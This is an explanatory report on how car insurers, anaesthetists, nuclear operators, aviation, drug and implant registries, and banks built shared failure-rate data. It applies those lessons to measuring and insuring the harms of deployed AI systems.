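Crash counts under the federal order can mislead because companies learn about crashes in different ways. If one carmaker's vehicles send data automatically after an impact and another's do not, the first will hear about more crashes and report more of them. The difference matters most for driver-assistance systems, because customers own those cars and may never tell the manufacturer about a crash, whereas a driverless-taxi operator usually knows within minutes.

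Even an accurate crash rate applies only to the conditions in which the cars drove. Waymo's results in Phoenix do not show how its cars would perform in snow, and a result for one version of the software may not hold for the next. Lin and colleagues want anyone comparing deployed AI systems to state in advance what outcome they will count, over what exposure, under which conditions and against which alternative. Most disputes over driverless-car safety concern one of those four choices.

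### AI medical devices

Medical device manufacturers have had to report failures to the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) for decades, and the requirement covers devices that use AI. They generally have 30 days to report a death, a serious injury, or a malfunction that could cause either if it happened again. The reports therefore include some near misses, which the new AI laws mostly leave out.

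The FDA lacks a count of device uses. It warns people not to calculate failure rates from its public database, because many events go unreported and the reports do not show how often the device was used. For example, one AI tool for reading scans might have 20 reports and another two. If hospitals used the first on 10 million scans and the second on 100,000, the first would have 2 reports per million scans and the second would have 20. A buyer who looked only at the number of reports would choose the second tool, even though its rate of reports is ten times higher.

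Babic, Cohen and colleagues (2025) found that fewer than five devices accounted for almost all FDA reports on AI devices cleared between 2010 and 2023. Most of the other devices may be safe, or hospitals may rarely use them, or nobody may connect their errors with the software, a connection that is easier to make when a driverless car crashes.

Santoro explains that other American rules on medical AI require companies to describe things like their training data and how they handle bias, but do not produce rates of harm. The EU's Article 73 will not add much either, because it requires the makers of AI medical devices to report only breaches of fundamental-rights law. They will continue to report deaths and injuries through Europe's existing system for medical devices.

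The missing number should often be easy to collect. Software that reads scans usually processes each one as a separate file, so a manufacturer or hospital could count the files every month. Finding the tumours that the software missed would be harder, since that means following patients for months or years after the scan.

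## When have industries paid for shared failure data themselves?

American car insurers have paid for shared failure rates since 1972, though no law requires them to. Anaesthetists and nuclear power companies have also pooled records of their failures at their own expense. But the anaesthetists never recorded exposure, and the nuclear companies keep most of what they learn confidential.

### The car insurers' institutes

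Three associations representing more than 500 insurers founded the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) in 1959, at first to support other organisations' safety work. Ten years later the insurers directed it to collect data on crashes and the cost of repairs, according to IIHS's account of its first 50 years. In 1972 IIHS set up the Highway Loss Data Institute (HLDI) to gather and analyse insurance claims. The insurers seem to have been motivated by cost rather than any single disaster. They were paying for repairs without knowing which models cost them most. One of HLDI's first findings, according to IIHS's *Who we are*, was that small cars had higher collision losses than large ones, though many people thought small cars were easier to steer out of trouble.

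Insurers and their trade associations pay for both institutes. Each insurer's share of the joint budget is proportional to its premiums for car liability insurance, according to IIHS's *Membership*. A new member pays 20% of its share in the first year, and this rises by 20 percentage points a year to the full share in the fifth. The more than 100 member insurers together collect 94% of US premiums for private car liability cover. IIHS's *Member groups* lists direct rivals such as State Farm, GEICO, Progressive and Allstate.

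The claims data cost little to produce. HLDI spent $4.82 million in 2024, about two-thirds of it on salaries, according to the tax filings in ProPublica's *Highway Loss Data Institute*. An insurer with 10% of the members' premiums would owe about $482,000 of that. Crash tests and other research cost much more. Members contributed a total of $600 million to the institutes between 1999 and 2024, or about $23 million a year.

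Members can use the detailed loss data and software that identifies a car's model and features from its serial number. The public gets yearly results for each make and model. An insurer that left would save its dues and could still read the public results, but it would lose access to the detailed data. Combining a club good (the detailed data) with a public good (the yearly results) limits free riding while still letting car buyers see the failure rates.

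### Claims per insured vehicle-year

Members with about 85% of the market's premiums send HLDI records of their policies as well as their claims, so the data include cars that had no accident. HLDI measures exposure in insured vehicle-years. One car insured for a year counts as one vehicle-year, and so do two cars insured for six months each. Two short formulas then give the failure rate and the cost:

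claim frequency = claims ÷ insured vehicle-years

average loss per vehicle-year = claim frequency × average payment per claim

Collision losses for 2022–24 models averaged $604 per vehicle-year (Huang, *Auto insurance*). A hypothetical 80 claims averaging $7,550 over 1,000 vehicle-years would produce that figure. Insurers already record when each policy starts and ends for billing, so counting vehicle-years costs them almost nothing extra.

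A vehicle-year is still an imperfect measure of use, because it does not show how far the car was driven. Huang explains that luxury cars have fewer collision claims partly because their owners often have more cars than drivers. Large two-door cars have high losses partly because they attract aggressive drivers. The rate therefore reflects both the model and the people who usually drive it. That is what an insurer needs to set a price, but it is not enough to prove that the car itself is dangerous.

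HLDI can better identify causes when carmakers share their own records. Thefts of Hyundai and Kia cars rose sharply from 2021, after social media videos showed how to steal models that lacked a common anti-theft device. In February 2023 the two companies began a software upgrade to stop the thefts. They gave HLDI the serial numbers of the eligible cars and the date each car received the upgrade.

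HLDI matched those numbers to insurers' records. *Reductions in Hyundai and Kia comprehensive losses* (Huang, 2025) reports that theft claims for the eligible cars had exceeded 37 per 1,000 vehicle-years in some months, compared with a national average of less than 3. After adjusting for the model, location, driver and other factors, Huang found that cars with the upgrade had 46% fewer theft claims than cars without it. They had 50% more vandalism claims, possibly because thieves damaged cars they then failed to steal. Owners who got the upgrade may also have been more careful in ways the insurers did not record, which may explain part of the difference in theft claims.

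The carmakers knew which software each car had, and the insurers knew which cars had been stolen. Similarly, an AI developer has records of model versions, while its business customers have records of harms.

### Why rival insurers share

No single insurer sees enough claims on most car models to rely on its own data alone. If 20,000 cars of one model were on the road for a year, with 80 claims per 1,000 cars, an insurer with 5% of them would see 80 claims. One with 20% would see 320, and by the actuaries' square-root rule it could give its own experience a weight of only 54%. The pool, with 85% of the cars, would see 1,360, more than the 1,082 needed for full credibility. Even a very large insurer therefore learns something from its rivals' data, and it needs new data the next year for new models.

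Insurers probably lose little by sharing data. They can still compete on how they choose customers, settle claims and set prices. They are also pooling data about other companies' products, so a bad result embarrasses a carmaker rather than the insurer that supplied the records. Hospitals or AI developers that report their own failures risk embarrassing themselves.

The claims data have probably made cars safer. HLDI found that collision losses were 15% to 17% lower for cars with electronic stability control, which helps prevent skids. IIHS says this finding and its own crash research led more manufacturers to install the system, which the federal government now requires.

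IIHS also estimates that its crash tests saved 48,352 lives between 1999 and 2024, a benefit it values at $538 billion, or nearly 900 times what members paid (IIHS, 2026). This is evidence about the crash tests, not the claims pool. *Lives saved through the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety’s crashworthiness ratings program* (Schumacher, Teoh and Nolan, 2026) compared death rates in cars that earned a "good" rating with those in cars that did not, then calculated how many more people would have died if the share of good-rated cars had never risen.

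That method attributes the whole improvement to the tests, though carmakers might have made some of it anyway. Schumacher and colleagues, who work for IIHS, tried to remove the effect of federal rules by comparing only cars that already had airbags and, in later model years, stability control. But they mostly did not adjust for drivers' age or vehicles' weight. The conclusion that the tests were worth their cost would hold even if the estimate were much too high, because a tenth of the estimated benefit would still be about $54 billion.

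### Anaesthetists open the insurers' files

In the early 1980s, the price of malpractice insurance rose sharply for American doctors. *The American Society of Anesthesiologists Closed Claims Project* (Cheney, 1999) reports that anaesthetists were 3% of insured doctors but accounted for 11% of the money paid for patient injuries. According to OpenAnesthesia, an educational website, anaesthetists then agreed with insurers to study past injuries and learn how to prevent them, so that insurers would have fewer claims to pay.

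The American Society of Anesthesiologists (ASA) organised a study of closed claims, meaning disputes that had already ended. *Closed Claims Study Seeks Data* (1986), from the Anesthesia Patient Safety Foundation (APSF), describes how the society provided practising anaesthetists to read claim files from several doctor-owned insurers and one commercial company, St. Paul Fire and Marine. The doctor-owned insurers had an unusually strong reason to take part, because their owners also paid the premiums.

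Reviewing claims only after they had closed reduced the legal risk, because a reviewer's notes could no longer affect the outcome of the case. The reviewers also left out identifying details. The database grew to nearly 3,000 claims from about 30 insurers, according to APSF's *Closed Claims Project Subject of ASA Panel*, though OpenAnesthesia lists 16 participating insurers as of 2017. Researchers outside the project can ask ASA for access to the data.

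The claims revealed patterns that no single hospital could have seen. Robert Caplan, one of the project's directors, and his colleagues reported in 1990 that breathing problems accounted for about a third of 1,541 claims, and that most of those patients died or suffered brain damage. Reviewers judged that better monitoring would have prevented most of these injuries, which strengthened the case for devices that measure blood oxygen and exhaled carbon dioxide.

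APSF (2001) reported fewer claims for death and brain damage in the 1990s than in earlier decades, and fewer and smaller payments to patients after adjusting for inflation. Premiums apparently fell too. An editor's note to Cheney's *Far Fewer Closed Claims Available; Director of Study Calls for Help* mentions several reports of reduced premiums but gives no figures. Cheney's committee was running short of claims to study, which he called "a good problem to have" because he took it as a sign of safer care.

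### Did anaesthesia deaths fall?

*Underwriting the Agent Economy* credits the project with helping to bring about "a sharp reduction in fatalities". Medical Economics, a trade magazine, gives a rate of two deaths per 10,000 patients in the early 1980s, and a widely repeated later figure is one death per 200,000 to 300,000 anaesthetics. Together, these figures imply that anaesthesia became 40 to 60 times safer.

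Lagasse (2002), in *Anesthesia safety*, tested this claim by reviewing death rates reported between 1966 and 2000 and analysing more recent hospital data. The reference usually given for the improvement did not identify the studies behind it. In the hospital data, Lagasse found about one anaesthesia-related death per 13,000 anaesthetics. That is a fall of about 60% from two per 10,000, which is substantial but far less than the popular account suggests. This estimate is uncertain because researchers define anaesthesia-related deaths differently and hospitals now operate on patients they would once have considered too ill.

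The project cannot settle the dispute because it doesn't record how many anaesthetics were given. Its reviewers can find what went wrong in each claim and which injuries are most common among the claims, but they cannot calculate how often an injury happens. Fewer claims could mean safer care, fewer operations, fewer participating insurers or fewer patients willing to sue.

The mix of claims can also mislead. If nerve injuries stay at 100 a year while all other claims fall from 900 to 400, their share of claims doubles from 10% to 20%. A reader might conclude that doctors had become more careless about nerves, even though no more patients had nerve injuries.

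The project's contribution to safer care is also hard to separate from other changes at the time. The ASA adopted its first monitoring standards in October 1986, only months after the review of claims began, and hospitals were already buying better monitors. The project seems to have helped identify what to fix, but there is no good estimate of how many lives it saved.

### Nuclear operators and Three Mile Island

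On March 28, 1979, a valve stuck open at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. The operators misunderstood what was happening and cut back the emergency cooling water, and part of the reactor's core melted. Eighteen months earlier, the same kind of valve had stuck open at Davis-Besse, an Ohio plant with a reactor from the same manufacturer, and the operators there had made the same mistake. Davis-Besse was running at low power and suffered no serious damage. An engineer at the manufacturer then urged the company to give operators clearer instructions, but the warning never reached the staff at Three Mile Island.

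The power companies founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) that December. Every company that runs a commercial reactor in the United States belongs to it and pays dues. Members report equipment failures and near misses, and INPO analyses them and warns other plants. Its inspectors, some on loan from other members, also visit and grade each plant roughly every two years.

Each nuclear operator has a financial stake in how the others perform. The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 limits operators' liability and requires them to carry insurance, currently $500 million for each site. If an accident costs more than that, all the operators share the excess, up to about $158 million for each reactor they run. A company with ten reactors could owe about $1.58 billion, spread over several years, for an accident at another company's plant.

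The operators also own a mutual insurer, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, which pays for damage to plants and for electricity lost during long shutdowns. A large claim by one member uses up money that belongs to all of them. The insurer requires its members to belong to INPO and considers INPO's grades when it sets premiums, so a careless operator that gets a bad grade pays more even if it never has an accident.

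Shared liability alone did not lead the companies to pool failure data. In 1975 Congress introduced the system of charging every operator, but three years later the companies still had no effective way to pass on the Davis-Besse warning. They created INPO only after an accident damaged the whole industry's reputation and made much stricter regulation likely.

INPO lets operators learn from one another's mistakes, but it keeps its plant reports and grades confidential, even from people who live near the plants. It does this so that staff will speak openly and managers won't have to defend every criticism in public. It gives some reports to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the federal regulator. Public Citizen's nuclear project sued to see them, but in 1992 a federal appeals court let the commission withhold them because INPO had supplied them voluntarily and did not normally publish them.

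The nuclear industry does measure exposure. For example, it counts unplanned automatic shutdowns per 7,000 hours of reactor operation, which is about a year for a reactor running 80% of the time. These shutdowns became much rarer after 1980, but the regulator also tightened its rules and operators gained experience, so it is unknown how much of the improvement was due to INPO.

### Pricing before there was a record

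Trout includes nuclear power among his case studies of how insurers price catastrophes. Insurers sold nuclear cover for more than 20 years before Three Mile Island. They reportedly assumed about one serious incident per 400 reactor-years, when there was too little operating experience to measure a rate. With 70 reactors running, that rate would mean a serious incident roughly every six years.

American power reactors have now run for about 5,000 reactor-years. At that estimated rate, they would have had 12 or 13 serious incidents. If "serious" means that part of the core melted, they have had two, at Fermi 1 near Detroit in 1966 and at Three Mile Island. Either the insurers were too pessimistic or reactors became safer than the ones they had in mind. Insurers could tolerate such an error because they set prices cautiously and limited their payouts.

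Specialist AI insurers are also selling cover before they have much claims data. But the early price of nuclear cover was based on a judgement about danger, and only decades of reactor operation showed how far off it might be.

### Which conditions hold for AI

| Condition | Car insurance | Anaesthesia | Nuclear power | AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Few payers | No, but trade associations organised them | Yes, one professional society | Yes | Few major developers, many deployers and insurers |
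| Common losses | Insurers cover the same car models | High premiums across the specialty | Operators pay for one another's accidents | Shared models and reputations, but no shared bill |
| Compulsory insurance or liability | Drivers must have cover in nearly every state | Hospitals often require cover | Federal law requires cover | No general requirement to insure |
| Stable technology | Mostly | Mostly | Yes | No |
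| Trusted host | IIHS and HLDI | ASA | INPO | None that holds both claims and usage |
| Exposure recorded | Yes | No | Yes | Mostly by developers, who rarely share it |

Sharing costs is easier with few payers, but a small number does not seem essential. More than 100 car insurers fund their shared institutes, including the Highway Loss Data Institute (HLDI), because trade associations brought them together and dues rise with premiums. The major AI developers are few enough to negotiate directly and could easily afford a budget the size of HLDI's. An AI pool would probably cost more at first, because insurers label claims by car model before sending them to HLDI, while most AI claims have no label.

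Common losses matter more. AI developers share a reputation, as nuclear operators do, but no law makes OpenAI pay when Anthropic's model causes harm. Insurers come closer to sharing losses, because many of their clients use the same few models. Those clients could also help insurers study failures, as anaesthetists did, if AI-related premiums rose enough to give them a reason. So far, many insurers have chosen to exclude AI from their coverage instead.

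Compulsory insurance gave car insurers a record of nearly every car, including the ones that never crashed. Without a similar requirement, AI insurers would have data only on companies that chose to buy cover, which may be unusually careful or unusually worried.

AI changes faster than any of these technologies. A 2015 Hyundai was still producing useful claims data in 2024, whereas a chatbot may be obsolete within a year. The Hyundai study suggests a partial answer, which is to record the software version and assign each month of use to the version running at the time. That makes the rates comparable, though a short-lived version may still produce too few claims.

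*Underwriting the Agent Economy* recommends that insurers set up a research body like IIHS to study the risks of AI agents. Even a trusted body would still depend on others for the denominator of a failure rate, as IIHS found when it studied driverless cars. For *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), IIHS researchers examined 736 crashes that companies had reported to the federal government between 2021 and 2024. They judged that a human driver would probably have reported 159 of them to the police.

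Waymo had voluntarily disclosed its mileage, so the researchers could divide its 64 driverless crashes by about 50 million miles and conclude that it crashed 68% less often than human drivers. They couldn't calculate a crash rate for Cruise, Zoox and the other companies, which had 70 crashes between them, because they didn't have those companies' mileage.

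## When has law or public money produced failure rates?

When companies do not volunteer their usage figures, a government can require them to report them or pay somebody to collect them. Regulators of aviation, insurance and medicine have done both. Bank supervisors have tried the less direct method of making the data valuable to the banks themselves.

Laws and public funding have produced failure rates when somebody counted exposure as well as failures. Reports alone provided warnings and lessons, which can save lives but don't measure how often something goes wrong.

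| Arrangement | Who pays | Why people contribute | Exposure | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US Aviation Safety Reporting System | Federal government | Confidentiality and limited immunity | None | Warnings and lessons |
| US aviation accident statistics | Federal government, plus airlines' reporting costs | Legal duty to report accidents | Flight hours and departures | Rates |
| US drug side-effect reports | Federal government and drug companies' fees | Duty for companies, voluntary for doctors and patients | None | Warnings |
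| Sentinel (US drug safety) | Federal government and drug companies' fees | Contracts with insurers and health systems | Time that known patients spend on a drug | Rates |
| US workers' compensation statistics | Insurers, and employers through their premiums | State regulation of insurance prices | Payroll by type of job | Rates |
| Joint registries | Implant suppliers in Australia, mainly hospitals in England and Wales | National programmes that cover nearly every hospital | Every joint replacement | Rates |
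| ORX (bank losses) | Member banks | Capital rules at first, then the value of the data | Banks' income | Rough rates, mainly for members |

### Why pilots report their own mistakes

In December 1974 a TWA airliner hit a mountain on its approach to Dulles airport, near Washington, killing all 92 people on board. About six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had misunderstood the same approach and narrowly avoided hitting the ground. NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing* notes that United shared the warning only within the company. The nuclear industry made the same mistake a few years later, when news of a stuck valve at the Davis-Besse plant never reached Three Mile Island.

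The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) responded in May 1975 by inviting pilots and others to report dangerous incidents, and promised not to punish most of those who did. Many distrusted the offer because the FAA could fine them or suspend their licences. Reynard explains in *The Acquisition and Use of Incident Data* that the FAA therefore asked the space agency NASA, which had no power to punish pilots, to receive the reports. The Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) opened in April 1976, and NASA still runs it with FAA funding.

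Reynard, a former director of the system, distinguishes two kinds of protection. Use immunity limits what the government can do with a report. NASA removes the names and may not tell the FAA who sent it, and the FAA may not use it to punish anyone. Transactional immunity protects the person who reported. If the FAA learns of a violation from another source, it can still record the violation, but it will not fine the pilot or suspend the licence if four conditions hold:

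- the violation was inadvertent
- it did not involve a crime, an accident or a lack of competence
- the FAA has not found the pilot in violation during the previous five years
- the pilot sent NASA a report within 10 days

NASA returns a dated strip from the report form, which the pilot can use to prove the last condition holds. Reynard thinks a reporting system could perhaps succeed without transactional immunity, but not without use immunity. The FAA narrowed transactional immunity in 1979. Reynard believes the original immunity would eventually have become politically impossible to keep, and that its collapse would have ended the reporting system too.

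The protections seem to work. Monthly reports rose from about 400 when the system opened to 8,841 in 2023. By the end of that year, NASA had received more than two million reports and issued 7,436 safety alerts. An airport can fix a confusing sign without knowing a failure rate. After one alert in 2023, Los Angeles airport agreed to enlarge a painted "X" so that pilots would not mistake a closed stretch of pavement for a taxiway.

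### What two million reports cannot show

The FAA warns that reports to the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) "should not generally be used to determine distributions or trends". Some people have never heard of the system, some groups are keener to report than others, and people are more likely to report incidents that seem serious. Some report mainly to protect themselves after breaking a rule. NASA does not investigate most reports, so a pilot's estimate of how far the plane dropped in turbulence may be badly wrong.

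The yearly totals alone don't show whether flying became safer. NASA received 107,879 reports in 2019 and 65,656 in 2020, a fall of 39%, but airlines cancelled much of their schedule during the pandemic, so there were fewer flights on which anything could go wrong. Between 2014 and 2023 the yearly total rose by 18%, which could mean more danger, more flying or more willingness to report.

Dividing the reports by flight hours would not give a failure rate, because nobody knows what share of incidents people report. The public database is even less suitable, because fewer than 20% of reports enter it, according to the FAA's *Business Rules*. NASA also passes any report of an accident to the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal accident investigator, so the system leaves out the worst failures by design.

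### Where aviation's rates come from

Aviation's published accident rates rely on separate, compulsory records of accidents and flying. Aircraft operators must notify the NTSB immediately of an accident, which federal rules define as an event that kills or seriously injures someone or substantially damages the aircraft. Airlines must also report their flight hours and departures to the Department of Transportation. Owners of private planes don't have to, so the FAA estimates their hours from a yearly survey. The NTSB can then divide accidents by hours flown.

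The National Academies' *An Assessment of NASA's National Aviation Operations Monitoring Service* (2009) calls fatal accidents per unit of air travel the most important measure of aviation safety. The choice of unit affects how airlines compare. Suppose two airlines each have one accident per million departures, but one's flights last an hour and the other's last ten. The first has 0.1 accidents per 100,000 hours and the second has 0.01. The second looks ten times safer per hour, though a passenger boarding either plane faces the same risk.

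Fatal aviation accidents are now so rare that they reveal little about everyday hazards. To calculate rates for events too minor for the NTSB, NASA surveyed pilots about how much they had flown and how often they had met particular problems, such as near collisions. But the National Academies recommended that nobody use the survey's public data to calculate rates or trends. The reviewers found no evidence that the survey team had planned its analysis or checked the early responses for problems. They did see some strengths in the method, so the failure reflects problems with this survey more than with surveys in general.

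### Drug reports and the Sentinel system

Like aviation, American drug safety has one system for warnings and another for rates. Drug companies must send the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) the reports of side effects they receive. Doctors and patients can also report, but don't have to. The FDA uses these reports to spot dangers that were too rare to appear in clinical trials. The reports can't be used to calculate a rate because, like the FDA's reports on medical devices, they don't show how often the product was used.

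The reports can be misleading, as they were for the blood thinner dabigatran. It went on sale in the United States in late 2010, and by the end of 2011 the FDA had received far more reports of serious bleeding with dabigatran than with warfarin, an older blood thinner. But doctors had known for decades that warfarin causes bleeding, so they had less reason to report another case.

The FDA checked the warning with Sentinel, then still a pilot project. In 2007, Congress had ordered the FDA to build such a system, three years after Merck withdrew its painkiller Vioxx because the drug raised the risk of heart attacks. The law required access to the records of 25 million patients by 2010 and 100 million by 2012.

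Sentinel uses existing patient records instead of voluntary reports. Insurers and health systems keep their own records and store a copy in a common format. The FDA's contractors send each of them the same computer program, which finds everybody who started a drug, adds up the days they took it, and counts those who later went to hospital with the side effect. They return only the totals. Because an insurer knows which patients it covers and for how long, Sentinel includes people who took the drug without any trouble, who are missing from voluntary reports.

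| Bleeding that led to hospital treatment, per 100,000 days on the drug | Dabigatran | Warfarin |
|---|---|---|
| Stomach or bowel | 1.6 | 3.5 |
| Brain | 0.8 | 2.4 |

Sentinel data let the FDA calculate bleeding rates for new users of dabigatran and warfarin, and in 2012 the agency concluded that dabigatran users did not seem to bleed more often. But it had not adjusted the rates for differences between the patients, and doctors may have given the newer drug, dabigatran, to healthier people. In 2014 the FDA published a larger study of more than 134,000 Medicare patients that adjusted for such differences. Dabigatran users had fewer brain bleeds than warfarin users but more major bleeding in the stomach and bowel, at 34.2 cases per 1,000 patient-years compared with 26.5.

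Drug companies pay for part of Sentinel through the fees that fund much of the FDA's drug programme, and taxpayers pay for the rest. In 2019 the FDA gave the Harvard Pilgrim Health Care Institute, which coordinates the system, a contract worth up to $220 million over five years, or about $44 million a year. Sentinel would have cost much more if the FDA had needed to collect the records itself, but insurers had already recorded prescriptions and hospital stays in order to pay for them.

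This method works only for harms that appear in medical records. If a drug makes people too drowsy to work and they never tell a doctor, Sentinel won't detect it.

### How price control created injury statistics

Employers in nearly every American state must have workers' compensation cover, which pays for injuries at work whoever was at fault. Insurers charge a premium per $100 of payroll, at a rate that depends on the job. Roofers cost much more to insure than office clerks, so an insurer has to know how much a building firm pays each group. The insurer checks the payroll after the policy ends and adjusts the bill. Workers' compensation insurers therefore collect exposure data, in this case payroll, to calculate what they charge, as car insurers do.

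Insurers did not have to share these records until states began to control prices. States introduced compulsory compensation in the 1910s, and officials feared that insurers would undercut one another, run out of money and leave injured workers unpaid. Officials wanted prices high enough to cover claims but low enough for employers to afford. They could not judge whether a price was right from one company's accounts, particularly for unusual jobs, so insurers pooled their figures in rating bureaus that proposed common prices.

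That looked like price-fixing, and in 1944 the Supreme Court ruled that federal antitrust law applied to insurance. The next year, the McCarran-Ferguson Act restored much of the insurers' exemption, but only where states regulated the business. States then passed laws banning excessive, inadequate or unfairly discriminatory prices, and let regulators demand the data needed to check compliance. Insurers had reason to cooperate because regulation protected their right to pool statistics.

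Today insurers send the payroll and claims for each policy to a statistical agent that the state has approved. In most states this is the National Council on Compensation Insurance, while California, New York and several others have their own bureaus. Insurers make the first report about 18 months after the policy starts and update it each year, because a back injury may go on costing money for a decade. The agent then calculates, for each type of job:

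loss cost = expected cost of claims ÷ (payroll ÷ 100)

If roofers in a state earned $500 million and their injuries cost $40 million (all figures here are invented), the loss cost would be $8 per $100 of payroll. If clerks earned $5 billion and their injuries cost $5 million, it would be 10 cents. The agent can also divide the number of claims by payroll to get a failure rate.

Price control has since loosened. Until the 1980s the bureaus usually proposed full prices, including insurers' expenses and profit. Most states now have them publish only the loss cost, and each insurer adds its own expenses and profit. The duty to report remains, partly because competing insurers and new entrants still need the statistics.

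Payroll is a convenient measure of exposure, but it isn't the same as time at work. If wages rise by 10% while hours and injuries stay the same, claims per dollar of payroll fall by about 9%, even though no job has become safer. Actuaries have to correct for wage growth before they compare years. The figures also leave out some large employers that cover their own losses instead of buying insurance.

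The way insurers use the data can also distort it. An employer with many past claims usually pays a higher premium than others in the same line of work. This gives employers a reason to prevent injuries, but also to discourage workers from claiming or to pay small medical bills themselves.

### How joint registries count every operation

A surgeon who replaces a hip may not see the patient again if the implant fails, because another hospital may do the second operation. Surgeons in Australia first proposed a national registry of joint replacements in 1993, partly because they knew little about how the operations turned out. The registry began collecting data in 1999 and covered the whole country by 2003.

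*Data Resource Profile* (Zhou, Wall and colleagues, 2025) describes how the registry works. Hospital staff fill in a form for every joint replacement and every revision, which is an operation to remove, replace or add a part. They record the patient, the operation and the exact implant, and post the forms to the registry each month. Registry staff check the forms against state health records, and the registry captures about 99% of operations. Patients can opt out, but the registry does not need their consent in advance, so it avoids the gaps that would appear if patients had to opt in.

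The registry calculates exposure from the original operations and counts revisions as failures. It also matches its patients to national death records, because an implant stops being at risk of revision when the patient dies. Suppose the registry follows 1,000 implants of one model for an average of four years, giving 4,000 implant-years. If 80 need revision, the rate is 2 per 100 implant-years. If the registry kept counting patients after they died, the denominator would be too large and the implant would look safer than it was.

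The registry then searches for implants that fail unusually often. A computer flags any model whose revision rate is more than twice the median for its class, if chance is unlikely to explain the difference. Statisticians and surgeons adjust for factors such as patients' age. If the difference remains, an independent panel of surgeons decides whether to name the model in the public annual report. Surgeons and hospitals get their own results confidentially, which probably makes them more willing to send in the forms.

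Revisions are an imperfect measure of failure because a patient may be too frail for another operation and live with a painful hip, which the registry will count as a success. Since 2020 the registry has also surveyed patients nationwide about their symptoms. In the pilot, only 50% to 70% of patients completed the questionnaires, while hospitals record 99% of operations.

Complete records have also made other research cheaper. Researchers used the registry to run a trial of blood-clot prevention with more than 15,000 patients for under A$1 million, while most large surgical trials cost more than A$5 million.

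The Australian registry had recorded 2.5 million operations by March 20, 2026, according to the Australian Orthopaedic Association's *AOANJRR milestone* (2026). The Healthcare Quality Improvement Partnership (HQIP), the charity that hosts the registry for England and Wales, reports more than 4.5 million in its *National Joint Registry Annual Report 2025* (2025). That registry now also covers other parts of the UK.

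### Who pays for the registries

Taxpayers funded Australia's joint replacement registry through grants until 2009, when Parliament passed a law to recover the cost through a levy on companies that supply joint implants. The government collects the levy and gives a grant to the surgeons' association that runs the registry. The Australian Department of Health's *Cost Recovery Implementation Statement* (2026) sets the levy at A$3.571 million for 2025–26, shared among 40 companies. The registry has recently been adding roughly 150,000 operations a year, so the levy comes to about A$24 per operation. The levy covers only data management, so the association must find money for other expenses elsewhere.

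Each company's share broadly follows its revenue from joint implants, but the law caps the charge at A$5,000 a year for each device. The cap shifts some of the levy onto devices with less revenue. Suppose the levy had to raise A$12,000 from three devices, one with 80% of the revenue and two with 10% each. Without a cap, the charge would be A$9,600 for the first device and A$1,200 for each of the others. With the cap, it would be A$5,000 for the first and A$3,500 for each of the others, nearly three times their proportional share. The government therefore wants to remove the cap, but does not expect to do so before November 2027.

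Companies object that they alone pay the levy, even though private health insurers also save money when implants last longer. The Australian Department of Health accepts that surgeons, patients, hospitals and insurers all benefit, but replies that suppliers gain from public confidence in their products and from data they can use to design new ones. A levy stops suppliers from free riding on one another, but the other groups can still benefit without paying.

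Compulsory charges also need careful drafting. Australia's original law placed the joint replacement register levy on the "sponsor" of each implant, and some companies paid although they did not meet the legal definition. The *Private Health Insurance (National Joint Replacement Register Levy) Amendment Act 2025* let the government's rules specify who must pay and retrospectively validated those payments.

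The National Joint Registry in England and Wales was first funded by a levy on implant sales. In April 2014 it started charging hospitals directly for each operation. The registry's *Economic model and price benchmarking* gives the charge as £15.60 including tax, down from £20. Hospitals had probably already been paying much of the levy through the price of implants.

The registry charges each hospital for the number of operations it submits or the number in national hospital statistics, whichever is higher. A hospital that submits 900 forms but has 1,000 operations in the national statistics pays for 1,000. Charging only for submitted records might give hospitals a reason to send fewer.

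In its first year of subscriptions, the registry spent about £667,000 more than it received. Subscriptions brought in £2.23 million and other sources £453,000, whereas levies had brought in £3.38 million in their last year. By 2024–25 the registry's income covered its costs. It collected £3.55 million in subscriptions and £898,000 from other sources, including suppliers and people who paid for access to data, and spent £3.95 million, according to HQIP's *Trustees' Report and Accounts 2024-25* (2025).

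### The hip implant that the registries exposed

DePuy, part of Johnson & Johnson, began selling the ASR metal hip in 2003. One version capped the patient's own bone and another replaced the whole joint. *Precaution, governance and the failure of medical implants* explains that European rules let companies sell a new implant without a clinical trial if it was similar enough to an existing one. So nobody knew how often the ASR would fail until surgeons had fitted it in thousands of people.

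*What is happening with hip replacement?* (Graves, 2011) reports that the Australian registry first published concerns about the bone-capping version in 2006. In 2007 the registry reported that surgeons were revising this version more than twice as often as similar implants, and in 2008 and 2009 it named both versions. DePuy withdrew them from Australia in December 2009 and from the rest of the world in August 2010. By then about 93,000 people had received one, including more than 5,500 Australians. Within six years of the operation, Australian surgeons had revised 13.6% of the full replacements and 11.1% of the bone-capping implants.

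DePuy Orthopaedics (2010) attributed the worldwide recall to new figures from England and Wales, which showed that 12% to 13% of patients needed a second operation within five years. If that rate held everywhere, more than 11,000 of the 93,000 would have needed one. The company also said that earlier data, including from national registries, had shown the ASR performing in line with similar implants. That is hard to reconcile with the Australian reports, which had named the bone-capping version three years in a row.

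Graves, who directed the Australian registry, credits it with greatly reducing use of the ASR in Australia before the withdrawal. He had an interest in that conclusion, but the published dates support the claim that the registry found the problem early. A handful of complaints could not have shown surgeons that the ASR failed much more often than the alternatives, because every model of hip implant sometimes fails.

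Even with a good failure rate available, nobody acted quickly, and the worldwide recall came three years after the 2007 report. The law had funded the count of failures but had not made clear who had to act on it. *Precaution, governance and the failure of medical implants* examines who was responsible for protecting patients once the data showed a problem, and concludes that the British system for governing implants failed.

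### Bank capital rules and ORX

Banks lose money through fraud, computer failures, lawsuits and staff mistakes. Supervisors call these operational losses. A single one can destroy a bank, as a trader's hidden bets did to Barings, a British bank, in 1995. In 2004 the Basel Committee, an international group of banking regulators, published the Basel II rules, which made banks hold capital against such losses.

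Under Basel II, a large bank could, with its supervisor's approval, use its own statistical model to calculate how much capital to hold against operational losses. The model had to estimate the yearly loss that the bank would exceed only once in 1,000 years. No bank could do that from ten years of its own records, so the rules also required banks to use outside data, from public sources or an industry pool.

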